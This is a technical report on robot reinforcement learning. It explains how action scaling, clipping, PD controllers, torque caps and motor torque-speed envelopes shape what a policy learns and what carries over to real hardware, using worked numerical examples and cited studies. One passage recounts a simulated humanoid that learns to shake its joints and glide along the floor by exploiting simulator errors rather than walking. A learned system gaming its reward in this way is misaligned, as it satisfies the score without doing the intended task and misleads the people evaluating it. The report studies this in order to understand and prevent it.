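# Actuator limits, action clipping and low-level controllers as safety constraints in robot learning

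## How a policy's output becomes motor torque

In robot learning, a policy is a trained function, usually a neural network, that maps sensor readings to actions. Engineers commonly train it in a physics simulator and then copy it to the robot. The network rarely drives the motors directly in either setting. It outputs a short list of numbers, often one per joint. Several layers of software then rescale these numbers, clip them to a permitted range, convert them into torques (turning forces), and clip the torques. Much of what keeps the robot within safe bounds is in these layers, which act on every command whether or not the training objective includes safety.

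### Reinforcement learning in a simulator

The usual training method is reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and error. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ibarz, Tan and colleagues, 2020) introduces it through a few terms. The state is the condition of the robot and its surroundings, including joint angles and speeds. The action is the policy's output. The dynamics determine how an action changes the state, and researchers write them as a transition probability, P(s′ | s, a), the chance of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. A reward function scores the result. Training adjusts the network to raise the expected sum of rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less.

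Learning by trial and error takes a great deal of experience, and robots can fall in simulation without damage. Isaac Sim, a simulator that runs on graphics processors, can generate nearly a million transitions per second, according to the survey *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (2024). The simulator contains the equations of motion, but the most popular algorithms for legged robots are "model-free", meaning that they don't use those equations and learn only from states, actions and rewards. The algorithm therefore can't separate the effects of physics from the effects of code that altered the action before the simulator applied it.

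### From network output to joint target

*Fiatlux* (2026), a benchmark in which a humanoid climbs a ladder and replaces a light bulb, uses a typical arrangement. Fifty times a second, the network outputs 53 numbers between −1 and 1, one for each joint. Software multiplies each number by 0.5 and adds the result to that joint's angle in a standing posture to get the joint target in radians. The target can therefore be at most half a radian (about 29 degrees) from the standing angle, a limit the designers set before training.

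A neural network can output values outside the allowed range, so many systems add action clipping, which replaces any such value with the nearest one inside the range. *PhaseSync-Exo* (2026) also clips the exoskeleton's joint target to keep it within the joint's permitted travel.

The policy's output differs between systems. In *ZEST* (2026), a method for teaching robots athletic skills, the policy outputs a correction to a reference motion instead of to a fixed posture. In *Bicycle Acrobatics with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the policy outputs a target speed for the robot's rear wheel, since a wheel can turn indefinitely and has no natural range of positions.

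### From joint target to torque

A low-level controller, the fast loop beneath the policy, turns the target into torque. The most common type is the PD (proportional-derivative) controller:

torque = K × (target angle − measured angle) − D × measured speed

K is the stiffness and D the damping, and engineers call the two together the gains. The first term acts like a spring that pulls the joint toward the target. The second acts like a damper that resists motion. (Some systems set a target speed as well, and the damping then multiplies the speed error.)

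A walking robot's joint normally doesn't end up at its target. According to the legged-locomotion survey, the joint never reaches the target during the motion. The policy sets the target wherever the spring will produce a useful torque, which can be well past the angle the leg needs.

The controller runs faster than the policy. The survey gives 50 Hz for a typical policy and 1,000 Hz for the torque loop. Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, ran a robot arm's policy at 100 Hz with a 1,000 Hz controller. Simulated loops are often slower than real ones. The bicycle robot's policy runs at 50 Hz, and its PD loop runs at 200 Hz in simulation and 8,000 Hz on the hardware, so each action lasts for four torque updates in training and 160 on the robot. The torque changes during each action, even though the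 network's output stays constant, because the controller reads new joint angles at every update.

Joint targets became the default partly because Peng and van de Panne (2017) found that these targets worked better than torques or speeds for animating simulated characters. In *Learning Torque Control for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) instead dropped the PD controller and trained a network that outputs torques directly, 200 times a second, for the four-legged Unitree A1. They still clamped every torque to between −33 and 33 N·m, in simulation and on the robot, to keep it safe.

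### The torque limit and the physics step

A torque limit of this kind follows the PD controller in most simulated robots. Isaac Lab, a training framework built on Isaac Sim, records the torque before and after the limit is applied. *Source code for isaaclab.actuators.actuator_pd* calls these values "computed effort" and "applied effort"; this report uses "commanded torque" and "applied torque". (The description at the top of the code reverses the signs of the error terms, but the code itself has them right.) The simplest limit is a fixed value for each joint. Other limits decrease as the joint speeds up, to match a real motor's torque-speed envelope.

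The pipeline in NVIDIA's *Newton Actuators* can delay a target by a set number of physics steps before it reaches the controller, to imitate slow communication or a slow motor. One or more clamping stages follow the controller.

What survives all this goes to the physics engine. In MuJoCo's *Computation*, a chapter of that simulator's documentation, the equation of motion is

M (dv/dt) + c = τ + Jᵀf

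where M is the robot's inertia, v its joint speeds, c the effect of gravity and of the robot's own rotation, and τ the applied forces, including those from the motors. The last term covers constraint forces, f, which the matrix Jᵀ converts into torques at the joints. The engine solves for the acceleration and advances the robot by one small step of time. Joint stops belong to f. When a joint reaches the end of its range, the engine adds a force that pushes it back. According to MuJoCo's *overview.rst*, the same solver handles joint limits and contacts between bodies, so a simulated joint stop is an approximation of the same kind as a simulated floor.

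### One joint with numbers

Suppose a joint has a stiffness of 50 N·m/rad and a torque limit of 30 N·m, and the policy sets a target 1 rad away. If the joint is at rest, damping contributes nothing, so the controller commands 50 × 1 = 50 N·m. The limit reduces this to 30 N·m before it reaches the physics engine.

If the policy instead sets the target 2 rad away, the commanded torque doubles to 100 N·m, but the applied torque is still 30 N·m. Every target more than 0.6 rad away (30 divided by 50) produces the same initial torque. This is called saturation, and during it a larger command does not increase the torque. Ignoring damping, the torque stays at its limit until the joint has turned 0.4 rad toward the 1 rad target, or 1.4 rad toward the 2 rad target. But a 50 Hz policy replaces the target after 0.02 seconds, often before the joint has turned 0.4 rad.

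A reward based only on forward speed has no term for the missing 20 N·m. Even a torque penalty may be the same for both targets. If it squares the applied torque, it is 900 for both, but if it squares the commanded torque, it is 2,500 for one and 10,000 for the other. Isaac Lab stores both torques, so whoever writes the reward can penalize either.

Designers can make saturation less common by choosing the action scale to suit the motor. *General Humanoid Whole-Body Control via Pretraining and Fast Adaptation* (2026) sets the scale for each joint of a Unitree G1 humanoid to a quarter of the torque limit divided by the stiffness. For the joint above, that gives 0.15 rad, so an output of 1 commands 7.5 N·m when the joint is at its default angle. The command can still exceed the limit when a load moves the joint. If the joint has been pushed 0.5 rad the other way, the same output commands 50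 × 0.65 = 32.5 N·m, which is above the 30 N·m limit. The paper's claim that this scaling ensures commands respect the torque limits is therefore too strong.

### Embedded and explicit constraints

Let g stand for everything between the network and the physics, including the scaling, the clipping, the PD controller and the torque limit. The transitions that the algorithm learns from then follow

P(s′ | s, g(a))

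and not P(s′ | s, a). The notation is a little too neat. The PD controller reads the joint's angle and speed, so g depends on the state as well as the action, and it runs several times for each action. Nor is the border between g and P always in the same place. With Isaac Lab's "implicit" actuators, the physics engine computes the PD law internally, and the framework can only estimate the resulting torque. None of this matters to the learning algorithm, for which g and P together are simply how the world responds.

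A limit inside g, or inside the physics, is an embedded constraint, meaning that the environment's dynamics or code enforce it without a term in the reward. It still shapes behaviour. Suppose a robot could jump onto a box from a shallow crouch if its knees delivered 45 N·m, but the code limits them to 30 N·m. The shallow jump never succeeds in training, so it never earns a reward. The policy may find a deeper crouch or a run-up, or it may fail to learn the jump. An observer could easily conclude, wrongly, that the policy had learned to protect the motors.

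An explicit constraint is a limit written into the learning problem itself. It can be a penalty: a function in Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab.envs.mdp.rewards* adds up how far the joints have gone past a set of soft limits, and *Flip Stunts on Bicycle Robots using Iterative Motion Imitation* (2026) penalises a joint outside its range with a weight of −1. It can also be a bound on a cost. In the constrained problem that *ActSafe* (2024) addresses, the policy must maximise reward while keeping its accumulated costs, such as 1 for each collision, below a threshold. A violation can also end the episode, which cuts off all future reward. Muraccioli and colleagues trained a humanoid's walking policy this way, with chance partly deciding whether a given violation ended the episode.

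A policy can violate an explicit constraint during training and is penalized when it does, so it can learn where the limit lies. It cannot exceed a hard torque cap in simulation, so it need not learn to stay below the cap. Behavior learned from penalties transfers to the robot in the network's weights, but an embedded constraint such as a torque cap transfers only if the robot's hardware already has it or someone reimplements it there.

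Many projects both enforce actuator limits and include them in the reward. *PhaseSync-Exo* enforces the torque-speed envelope in simulation and also has reward terms for saturation, joint limits and torque. The legged-locomotion survey describes penalties for physical limits as normal practice. Many robot policies therefore get some training signal about their limits, though a small penalty may teach them little when a hard cap is also in place.

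### What "safe in simulation" describes

Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) analysed the same structure for safety filters, which replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. When the filter is treated as part of the environment, they write, the agent learns "an unsafe policy that acts in a safeguarded environment". They also proved, under mild assumptions, that the best achievable return is the same whether the filter belongs to the environment or to the policy, so a high return in training does not show where the safety comes from.

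Clipping to a range is the simplest kind of safety filter. A torque limit restricts only torque, so it offers much less protection than filters that allow only actions from which the system can stay safe indefinitely. In simulated trials of a humanoid under aggressive speed commands, Muraccioli and colleagues found that 84% of runs ended with a joint past its limit and the other 16% with a collision between parts of the robot. Adding a torque cap did not change this.

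A claim that a policy never exceeded 30 N·m in simulation may therefore be true only because g caps the torque. An untrained network with random outputs would also stay within that limit. To learn about the policy, one would have to examine the torques it commands before the cap is applied, or loosen the cap and measure the torques again.

Learning is harder because the learner has limited information about g. Clipping gives many different actions the same result, which weakens the training signal. Some designs, such as *Fiatlux*, feed the previous action back into the network, but that action is the network's own output, not the torque the joint received.

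The real robot's g may also differ from the simulator's. This is one source of the sim-to-real gap, which *A Survey of Robotic Navigation and Manipulation with Physics Simulators* (Wong, Kang and colleagues, 2026) defines as a policy's score in simulation minus its score in reality. *ZEST* reduces the mismatch by keeping the PD gains the same in simulation and on the robot. After many experiments with legged robots, Ibarz and colleagues concluded that motor behaviour and missing delays were the main causes of simulator error, though they noted that the field had no consensus on this. The humanoid of Muraccioli and colleagues exceeded its torque limits 3.14 times per second in simulation and 8.97 times per second in reality, even though its training had explicitly included those limits. The control layers may have contributed to this difference, but so may the real robot's mass, which differed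 from the manufacturer's model by more than 8 kg, an error the team could only partly correct.

The simulated physics that receives g(a) is also an approximation, and a policy can exploit its errors. In an example from the legged-locomotion survey, training a standard simulated humanoid with a reward for walking forward often produces a policy that shakes the joints at high frequency and glides along the floor.

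## Action clipping and what the learner can see of it

Action clipping is often the first limit applied to a policy's output before it reaches the motors. How much information the learning algorithm receives about the clipping depends partly on where in the software the clipping happens.

### Where clipping happens

Clipping, or an equivalent operation, can happen in the policy, in a wrapper around the environment, at the input of the low-level controller, or in the simulator.

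Soft actor-critic (SAC), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, bounds its actions inside the policy. It draws a number from a Gaussian distribution, passes it through the tanh function, which maps any number to between −1 and 1, and scales the result to the environment's declared action range. MathWorks describes this behaviour for MATLAB's SAC agent when the action space is bounded. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual algorithm for legged robots, normally draws actions from an unbounded Gaussian and leaves the clipping to other code.

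The clipping code is often a wrapper, a layer between the algorithm and the simulated task. Gymnasium, a widely used interface for such tasks, has a wrapper that clips each action to the task's range. Since version 1.0.0, this wrapper has listed the allowed range as infinite. This is accurate because the wrapped task accepts any number, but it hides the real bounds from algorithms that could use them.

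How Isaac Lab clips actions depends on the learning library. The example in Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab_rl.rl_games* clips actions at 1.0. In March 2025, Isaac Lab added a clip setting for RSL-RL, a library popular for legged robots, but it is off by default (None). Isaac Lab's *Adds clip range for JointAction* (2024) introduced a clip range for each joint, which applies after scaling to the target sent to the controller. This range is also off unless the user sets it.

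Simulators can have their own limits. A MuJoCo model can give each actuator a control range, and the engine clamps the input to that range. Isaac Sim can store a torque limit in the robot's file. NVIDIA's *Isaac Sim Core (Actuators)* gives the example of 87 N·m for a Franka arm joint.

With these defaults, an Isaac Lab walking task may have no action clip, which surprises users. In *Why are the action spaces infinite?*, a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user training the four-legged Unitree Go2 asked why the range was infinite when the motors have finite capacity, and whether clipping happened somewhere else. The only reply sent the user to GitHub. Developers have disagreed about whether Isaac Lab or the learning libraries should handle the bounds. In a GitHub discussion, the contributor Toni-SM told renezurbruegg (2024) that the libraries should.

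Bounds can affect learning even if no action reaches them. Raffin (2025), in *Getting SAC to Work on a Massive Parallel Simulator*, found that Isaac Lab's task for the Unitree A1 declared an action range of −100 to 100. The task multiplies actions by 0.25, so a joint target could be 25 radians (1,432 degrees) from the default angle. PPO still worked because its first samples mostly lie between −3 and 3, whatever the declared range. After training, fewer than 0.1% of its actions were outside −5 to 5. SAC scaled its actions to the whole range, so the simulated robots thrashed about and learned nothing. SAC solved the task after Raffin cut the range to 3% of its original size, enlarged the network and reduced the initial exploration.

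### Action aliasing

When an action is clipped, every output beyond the bound leads to the same next state and reward, which Markgraf and colleagues call action aliasing. The return therefore contains no information about how far the output exceeded the bound.

Suppose one output of a Gaussian policy has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the environment clips actions at 1. A sample falls below 1 only when it is more than four standard deviations under the mean, which happens about once in 32,000 draws. The environment clips every other sample to 1, so samples of 1.2 and 4 move the robot in the same way.

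Policy-gradient algorithms such as PPO decide how to change the mean by averaging this quantity over many samples:

Q(s, u) × (u − μ) / σ²

Here u is the sampled action, μ the mean, σ the standard deviation, and Q(s, u) the expected return after taking action u in state s. A sample with a high return moves the mean toward itself. Since Q is the same for every clipped sample, their effects on the mean almost cancel out, and only the rare unclipped samples can shift it.

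If each action below 1 earns one more unit of return than an action of 1, the expected gradient for the mean is about −0.00027. With the mean at 1 it would be −0.80, some 3,000 times larger. If chance alone makes returns vary with a standard deviation of 1, and the algorithm subtracts the average return as usual, it needs about 56 million samples before the noise in the gradient estimate shrinks to the size of the expected gradient.

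If the best available action is the upper bound of 1, the gradient pushes the policy's mean outward. With the mean at 1, random exploration would put half of the samples below the bound. Moving the mean to 2 or 3 eliminates nearly all of these without reducing reward. A mean well beyond the bound can therefore be useful during training.

### The clipped-action policy gradient

An early remedy corrected the gradient estimate. Fujita and Maeda (2018), in *Clipped Action Policy Gradient*, started from the standard estimator, which multiplies Q by ∇ log π(u|s), the direction that makes the sampled action more likely. For a range from α to β, they replaced that direction with

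- ∇ log Π(α|s) if u ≤ α
- ∇ log π(u|s) if α < u < β
- ∇ log (1 − Π(β|s)) if u ≥ β

where π is the policy's probability density and Π(x|s) is the probability of drawing a value of x or less. The formula treats all samples beyond a bound as one event, "the action was at the bound", and uses the probability of that event.

The proof uses the fact that Q is constant beyond β, so only the average of ∇ log π over that region affects the expected gradient. That average equals ∇ log (1 − Π(β|s)). Replacing the varying values with their average leaves the expected gradient unchanged and reduces the variance of the estimate. *Marginal Policy Gradients* (2018) later extended the result to a broader class of distributions, with a stronger guarantee on the variance.

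In the Gaussian example, the estimator would need about 60,000 samples instead of 56 million for the noise to match the signal. The method reduces the noise but is unbiased, so the expected gradient is still −0.00027.

Fujita and Maeda tested the method on ten simulated MuJoCo tasks, with 50 training runs for each combination of task and algorithm. Judging by the p-values in their results table, it significantly improved learning over the first million steps on seven tasks with PPO and on four with TRPO, an older relative of PPO. Their text gives the counts as three and seven. On the humanoid task with ten million steps, the method raised PPO's score, averaged over training, from 3,107 to 3,650. In a simpler test problem, the benefit almost disappeared when the batches were large and shrank when actions rarely left the range.

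### Squashing, bounded distributions and penalties

Another remedy is to build the bounds into the policy's distribution, as SAC does. Squashing with tanh gives

a = b + c × tanh(x)

where x is the Gaussian sample, b the middle of the range and c half its width. The algorithm must then correct the log-probability of each action by subtracting log(1 − tanh²(x)) and log c, since squashing packs the samples more tightly near the bounds.

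Tanh maps every x to a different action, so strictly speaking there is no aliasing, but the differences are tiny near the bounds. With a range of −1 to 1, an x of 3 gives 0.995 and an x of 4 gives 0.9993. The slope of tanh is about 0.01 at 3, compared with 1 at the centre, so a policy that has drifted this far out still gets little signal to return.

A beta distribution only produces values within its range, so it needs no squashing. AntoineRichard proposed adding both options to RSL-RL. However, Fujita and Maeda pointed out that a beta policy must become nearly deterministic to choose the end of its range reliably, whereas a clipped Gaussian only has to move its mean.

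A penalty on the excess attacks the problem more directly. A common form is

h = w × ‖u − clip(u)‖²

which the environment subtracts from the reward. The weight w sets its strength. In the Gaussian example, this adds a gradient of about −4w for the mean. Even with w at 0.1, that is −0.4, roughly 1,500 times the signal from the return. The penalty turns the clip's range into an explicit constraint as well as an embedded one.

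The penalty works only if it is computed from the raw output. If a wrapper clips the action before the environment computes the reward, u and clip(u) are the same and the penalty is always zero. A penalty on jerky actions can fail in a similar way, because an output that jumps between 2 and 5 is constant after clipping at 1. The weight also has to be chosen carefully. Raffin tried a penalty for keeping SAC's actions away from their bounds and found it "hard to tune".

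### Bounds from joint limits

Clipping matters less when the action range is chosen well. Raffin set the bounds for SAC to the range that contained 95% of the actions of a PPO policy that had already learned the task. This method requires training a policy first.

Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026), in *Bridging the Gap*, calculated the bounds from the robot instead. Their method, RSL-RL-SAC, takes the distance from each joint's default angle to its soft limits, which are set a little inside the hard stops, and divides by the action scale:

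a_min = −(default angle − lower soft limit) / scale

a_max = (upper soft limit − default angle) / scale

A joint with a default angle of 0.2 rad, soft limits of −0.8 and 1.0 rad, and a scale of 0.25 has an action range of −4 to 3.2. Tanh squashing keeps every action inside that range, so the policy cannot set a target beyond the soft limits. Sabatini and colleagues write that hard limits worked less well because they "introduce suboptimal regions", but they give no figures for this.

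They also start training with a small standard deviation, 0.15, to keep the first actions near the default posture. But their formula maps a network output of zero to the middle of the soft range, which in the example is 0.1 rad, while the default angle is 0.2 rad. The middle of the range equals the default angle only when the limits are symmetric about that angle.

With these bounds and several other changes, including the handling of episodes that run out of time, SAC matched PPO's reward on seven legged robots and exceeded it on the humanoids. SAC still took longer to train. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the bounds.

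Such bounds also limit torque, and the maximum torque varies with the joint's position. If the target must stay within the soft limits, a joint with a stiffness of 50 N·m/rad that is 0.1 rad from its limit can push toward that limit with at most 5 N·m. Raffin quotes the researcher Nico Bohlinger, who observed that policies often set targets outside the joint limits to get more torque, which helps a robot recover from a hard push. Sabatini and colleagues' results suggest that robots can walk over rough ground despite the reduced torque, at least with the gains they used.

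### Safeguarding the environment or the policy

Clipping, like some other safety filters, projects an action onto the nearest permitted one. Designers can treat this projection as part of the environment, so that the algorithm learns about it only through experience, or as the last layer of the policy, so that the algorithm can calculate its effect. Markgraf and colleagues compared the two approaches in theory and in experiments. They proved that both have the same best achievable return, but the proof does not establish which one learns better.

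The choice of arrangement makes no difference for some algorithms. A2C, a simpler relative of PPO, draws random actions, and its critic, a second network that estimates future return, depends only on the state. Markgraf and colleagues proved that this kind of algorithm makes identical updates under either arrangement, and their unmodified A2C results agreed to the last digit on all four tasks. The proof doesn't cover PPO, but PPO normally also uses random actions and a state-only critic, so the choice probably matters little for most legged robots.

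Whether the projection is in the environment or the policy matters for algorithms such as TD3, whose deterministic policy learns by following the gradient of a critic that takes the action as an input. If the projection is in the environment, a perfect critic is flat beyond the boundary, because all actions that project to the same permitted action have the same value, so the policy gets no gradient to bring it back. If the projection is in the policy, the critic receives only permitted actions, but the gradient must pass through the projection's derivative. For two outputs of 3 and 0.2, clipping at 1 gives 1 and 0.2, with derivatives of 0 and 1, so the first output gets no gradient.

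Errors in a learned critic can leave some slope where a perfect critic would be flat, but they can't restore a gradient that the projection's zero derivative has removed. Markgraf and colleagues therefore expected aliasing to do more harm when the projection is in the policy, and their TD3 experiments mostly supported this. On a simulated quadrotor, the average return was −49.4 with the projection in the environment and −66.3 with it in the policy. On a navigation task, the figures were −34.2 and −51.3. On a pendulum, the policy version did slightly better.

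With the better of two extra training terms, the policy version matched or beat the penalised environment version on every task, but training took roughly 3 to 12 times as long. One term is a loss that pulls each forbidden action toward its projection, which can bring the policy to the boundary of the permitted set but not into its interior. The other is a second critic that estimates future penalties, which can also move the policy into the interior.

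Kasaura, Miura and colleagues (2023) found in *Benchmarking Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Robotics Control with Action Constraints* that leaving the projection in the environment and training the critic on raw actions performed about as well as specialised algorithms. They also tested mappings that avoid the projection's zero derivative by shrinking actions toward the centre of the permitted set instead of moving them to the nearest point. These mappings were competitive with the existing specialised methods and took less computing time.

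In *Action Mapping for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Environments with Constraints*, Theile, Dirnberger and colleagues (2024) replaced projection with two networks. They trained one to generate permitted actions, then trained the other to choose among them. The first network can make mistakes, so the method does not guarantee that every action is permitted.

### Whether the policy has learned to be safe

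A policy's raw outputs are the best evidence of whether it has learned to stay within the range. Markgraf and colleagues counted how often the safeguard changed an action. The table shows their average results for TD3 with the safeguard in the environment, both without a penalty and with the heaviest penalty they tried (w = 2).

| Task | Interventions, no penalty | Interventions, w = 2 | Return, no penalty | Return, w = 2 |
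|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.01 | 0 | −11.5 | −45.5 |
| Quadrotor | 194.2 | 45.9 | −49.4 | −42.8 |
| Navigation | 83.9 | 97.5 | −34.2 | −48.1 |
| Building energy | 17.2 | 0 | −16.1 | −20.9 |

The unpenalised pendulum policy almost never needed its safeguard, while the quadrotor policy relied on it heavily. Both were trained with the same method, and the difference came from the task. Balancing a pendulum already keeps it near a safe state. In the navigation task, an obstacle always lies between the start and the goal, so the best route requires actions close to the forbidden ones.

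The penalty cut the quadrotor's interventions by three quarters and improved its return. On the navigation task, it increased interventions and lowered the return, although a lighter penalty (w = 0.5) helped slightly. Results varied widely between runs. The quadrotor averaged 45.9 interventions, with a standard deviation of 40.8. A penalty can teach a policy to respect the range, but confirming that it has requires counting the interventions.

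Markgraf and colleagues did not run the trained policies with the safeguard switched off, but we can calculate the likely effect of removing a clip for a single joint. The Gaussian example had an output of 3. With an action scale of 0.5 rad and a stiffness of 50 N·m/rad, clipping that output to 1 puts the target 0.5 rad from the default angle, so a joint at rest at the default angle gets a commanded torque of 25 N·m. Without the clip, the target is 1.5 rad away and the commanded torque is 75 N·m. A separate torque limit may reduce this torque. Without one, the joint gets three times the maximum torque it got in that situation during training.

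Changing the clip limit after training causes a similar problem. If the limit is raised from 1 to 2, the same output commands 50 N·m instead of 25 N·m. Training gave no information about the effect of an action of 2, because every output above 1 was clipped to 1. Lowering the limit to 0.5 halves the original torque to 12.5 N·m. This puts less load on the motor but may not be safer, because a walking robot that needed the full 25 N·m to catch itself could fall.

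The clip belongs on the robot even when it rarely acts in simulation. Removing it changes nothing if the raw outputs always stay inside the range, but tests can establish this only for the situations they include. A push or a faulty sensor may produce outputs that never appeared in testing.

Whether an action limit carries over to the robot depends on where it was applied during training. A tanh layer inside the network transfers with the weights if the exported file includes both the layer and the scaling that follows it. A clip in a wrapper or a simulator's control range must be rebuilt on the robot, like any other embedded constraint, with the same bounds and at the same point in the processing chain.

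## Motor torque and speed limits

A constant torque limit is often wrong for a fast-moving joint, because a motor loses torque as it speeds up.

### The rectangle in the robot description file

Simulators usually load a robot from a description file, commonly in URDF (Unified Robot Description Format). According to the reference page *&lt;Joint&gt; element*, URDF requires a maximum effort (torque, for a hinge) and a maximum velocity for every hinge with a limited range. The example joint on that page has limits of 30 N·m and 1 rad/s. *Joint Safety Limits Explained* describes how a controller would enforce these limits by cutting any larger torque command to 30 N·m, blocking torque that would push the joint past its maximum speed, and damping the joint if it is already moving too fast.

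A constant torque limit and a constant speed limit form a rectangle on a graph of torque against speed. Under these limits, the joint can apply full torque at any speed up to the maximum. A motor cannot deliver its highest torque at its highest speed, so the rectangle can be wrong even when both limits are correct.

### Deriving the real envelope

A motor's torque τ is proportional to the current i in its windings:

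τ = K × i

where K is the motor constant. The current depends on the voltage left over to drive it. A spinning motor is also a generator, and it produces a voltage against its own supply, called back-EMF (EMF stands for electromotive force), that grows with the speed ω. The applied voltage V must cover both the back-EMF and the resistance R of the windings:

V = i × R + K × ω

The same K appears in both equations because energy is conserved: the electrical power spent against the back-EMF, i × Kω, equals the mechanical power, τ × ω. Google DeepMind's *MuJoCo DC Motor Model*, which documents a motor type in that simulator, combines the two equations into

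τ = (K / R) × (V − K × ω)

Torque falls linearly with speed, from the stall torque, KV/R, at zero speed to zero at the no-load speed, V/K. The derivation assumes that the current settles instantly, which is reasonable if the winding responds much faster than one simulation step.

The motor driver also limits the current, mainly to prevent overheating. This caps torque, giving the torque-speed line a flat top. The driver can also reverse the voltage, which adds a matching line for torque in the other direction. Together these boundaries form a parallelogram, the motor's torque-speed envelope.

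### A worked example

Suppose a joint has a 60 V supply, a motor constant of 3 N·m/A, a resistance of 0.9 Ω and a current limit of 33.3 A, with the gearbox included in these figures. Its stall torque would be 200 N·m without the current limit, which reduces it to 100 N·m. Its no-load speed is 20 rad/s.

At 10 rad/s the back-EMF is 30 V. The remaining 30 V is just enough to drive 33.3 A, so the joint can still produce its full 100 N·m. At 15 rad/s the back-EMF is 45 V, and the remaining 15 V drives only 16.7 A, which gives 50 N·m. A description file with limits of 100 N·m and 20 rad/s would still allow 100 N·m at 15 rad/s.

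During braking, the back-EMF helps drive the required current instead of opposing it. Braking with 100 N·m at 15 rad/s therefore takes only 15 V at the motor's terminals, while driving the joint forward with the same torque at the same speed would take 75 V, more than the supply provides.

| Joint speed (rad/s) | Rectangle (N·m) | Real limit, driving (N·m) | Real limit, braking (N·m) |
|---|---|---|---|
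| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 15 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| 18 | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| 20 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The simulation also overstates the motor's power. The real motor's mechanical output peaks at 1,000 W, at 10 rad/s, but the simulated motor can deliver 2,000 W at the corner of the rectangle, where torque and speed are both at their limits.

Friction adds a smaller difference between driving and braking torque. For one of its joint motors, Unitree lists a maximum of 31.7 N·m in the direction of rotation and 34.4 N·m against it. Gearbox friction is a likely reason, since it opposes the motion and so reduces driving torque and increases braking torque.

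### The envelope in simulators

Isaac Lab's DC motor model, described in Isaac Lab's *isaaclab.actuators*, limits the torque at each speed to the range between

τ_max = min(τ_stall × (1 − ω/ω₀), τ_limit)

τ_min = max(τ_stall × (−1 − ω/ω₀), −τ_limit)

where ω₀ is the no-load speed and τ_limit the torque at the current limit. The Newton physics engine uses the same formula. In the example joint at 15 rad/s, it allows anything from −100 to 50 N·m. If an outside force spins the joint at 22 rad/s, τ_max becomes −20 N·m, so the motor brakes even when the controller commands no torque.

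This model needs three numbers, and a URDF file has fields for only two of them. The third, the stall torque, is easy to get wrong because Isaac Lab calls it "saturation_effort" and describes it in the settings as the motor's peak torque. A user who takes "peak" to mean the highest torque the joint delivers would enter 100 N·m instead of 200. The simulated torque limit would then start to fall as soon as the joint moves, and at 15 rad/s the joint could deliver 25 N·m instead of 50.

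A simulated torque limit can also be too high. PlaCo's *Joint, velocity and torque limits*, from the documentation of a robot planning and control library, tells users to put the stall torque in the URDF's effort field. A simulator that treats that field as a constant limit would allow the example joint 200 N·m at every speed up to 20 rad/s.

PhysX, the physics engine beneath Isaac Sim, has a built-in envelope of its own. NVIDIA's *Articulation Joint Drive Performance Envelope* defines it with two inequalities:

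|τ| ≤ τ_max − a × |ω|

|ω| ≤ ω_max − b × |τ|

The constant a accounts for losses that grow with speed, and b is the slope of the torque-speed line. Because both inequalities use absolute values, they limit braking as tightly as driving. If a were zero and b matched the example joint, the model would limit braking torque at 15 rad/s to 50 N·m, half of what the motor can produce. NVIDIA also lists effects that the model leaves out, including temperature and anything that changes quickly.

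All of these envelopes are embedded constraints. Unlike with a constant cap, the same command can produce different torques at different joint speeds. Most policies receive joint speeds as inputs, so they can learn at which speeds the available torque drops.

### KAIST Hound with and without the envelope

In *Actuator-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for High-Speed Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2023; journal version in IEEE Robotics & Automation Magazine, June 2025), Shin, Song and colleagues measured how much the motor's torque-speed envelope matters on a real robot. They used KAIST Hound, a 45 kg quadruped built for fast running. Its policy sets joint targets 100 times a second, and a PD controller with a stiffness of 50 N·m/rad turns them into torques. During training, the simulator clipped any torque outside the envelope.

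The envelope applies to motors, but the policy controls joints, so the software converted joint torques and speeds into motor values, clipped the motor torques, and converted the results back to joint torques. Hound's knee gearbox is mounted on the output of its hip, so the knee motor's speed is the knee joint's speed times the gear ratio, plus the hip joint's speed.

Shin and colleagues also accounted for magnetic saturation. At high current, the iron core of a motor can't carry much more magnetic flux, so each extra ampere adds less torque. They capped the envelope at the torque where this shortfall reaches 20%, and on the robot they sent extra current to make up for it.

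Their first test was entirely in simulation. They trained a policy without the envelope, then ran it with the envelope off and on. Below 3 m/s, the envelope made no difference because the policy's torques were already inside it. From about 4 m/s, the policy earned less reward with the envelope on, and the difference grew with speed.

They then ran policies on a treadmill, raising the speed in steps of 0.5 m/s. A run counted as a success if the robot kept up for 10 seconds. Policies trained with and without the envelope had both reached 6.5 m/s in simulation. The table shows the best speeds on the real robot for these policies and for two versions that each lacked one of the team's other improvements.

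| Version | Best speed on the robot (m/s) |
|---|---|
| Full method | 6.5 |
| No reward for a symmetrical gait | 6.0 |
| Original, heavier feet | 5.5 |
| No torque-speed envelope in training | 4.5 |

Leaving out the motor envelope reduced the robot's speed by 2 m/s, more than either of the other changes did. The gait reward also relates to motor limits, because without it the policy loaded one side of the robot more heavily, and a single saturated motor limited the whole robot.

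Shin and colleagues calculated a reward gap, the average reward in simulation minus the average reward on the robot, to see where the two policies diverged. They excluded reward terms that depend on foot contact because the robot's contact estimates were noisy at speed. The gap stopped growing at 3.5 m/s for the policy trained with the envelope but kept growing for the other policy, with which the robot fell at 5 m/s.

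The two curves separate at about the speed where the second policy begins to command torques outside the envelope, so missing torque is a convincing explanation for the fall. Other simulation errors, such as a wrong mass, would have affected both policies. The evidence comes from one robot, and the paper gives a single best speed for each version but does not report how many separately trained policies it tested on the hardware. Still, a difference of four speed steps is hard to attribute to chance.

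The measurements at 6.5 m/s also show why it is useful to model braking correctly. Just after a foot landed, the knee motor was braking, and its torque followed the sloping edge of the envelope, where the torque limit is higher for braking than for driving. PhysX's symmetrical limits would probably have cut off some of that torque in simulation. Braking also sends current back to the battery, so the team charged it to 81 V instead of the full 84 V to leave room for that charge.

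The robot reached 5.9 m/s on an outdoor athletics track with the same command as in the 6.5 m/s treadmill run. It ran 100 metres nine times without falling.

### Penalties on commanded and applied torque

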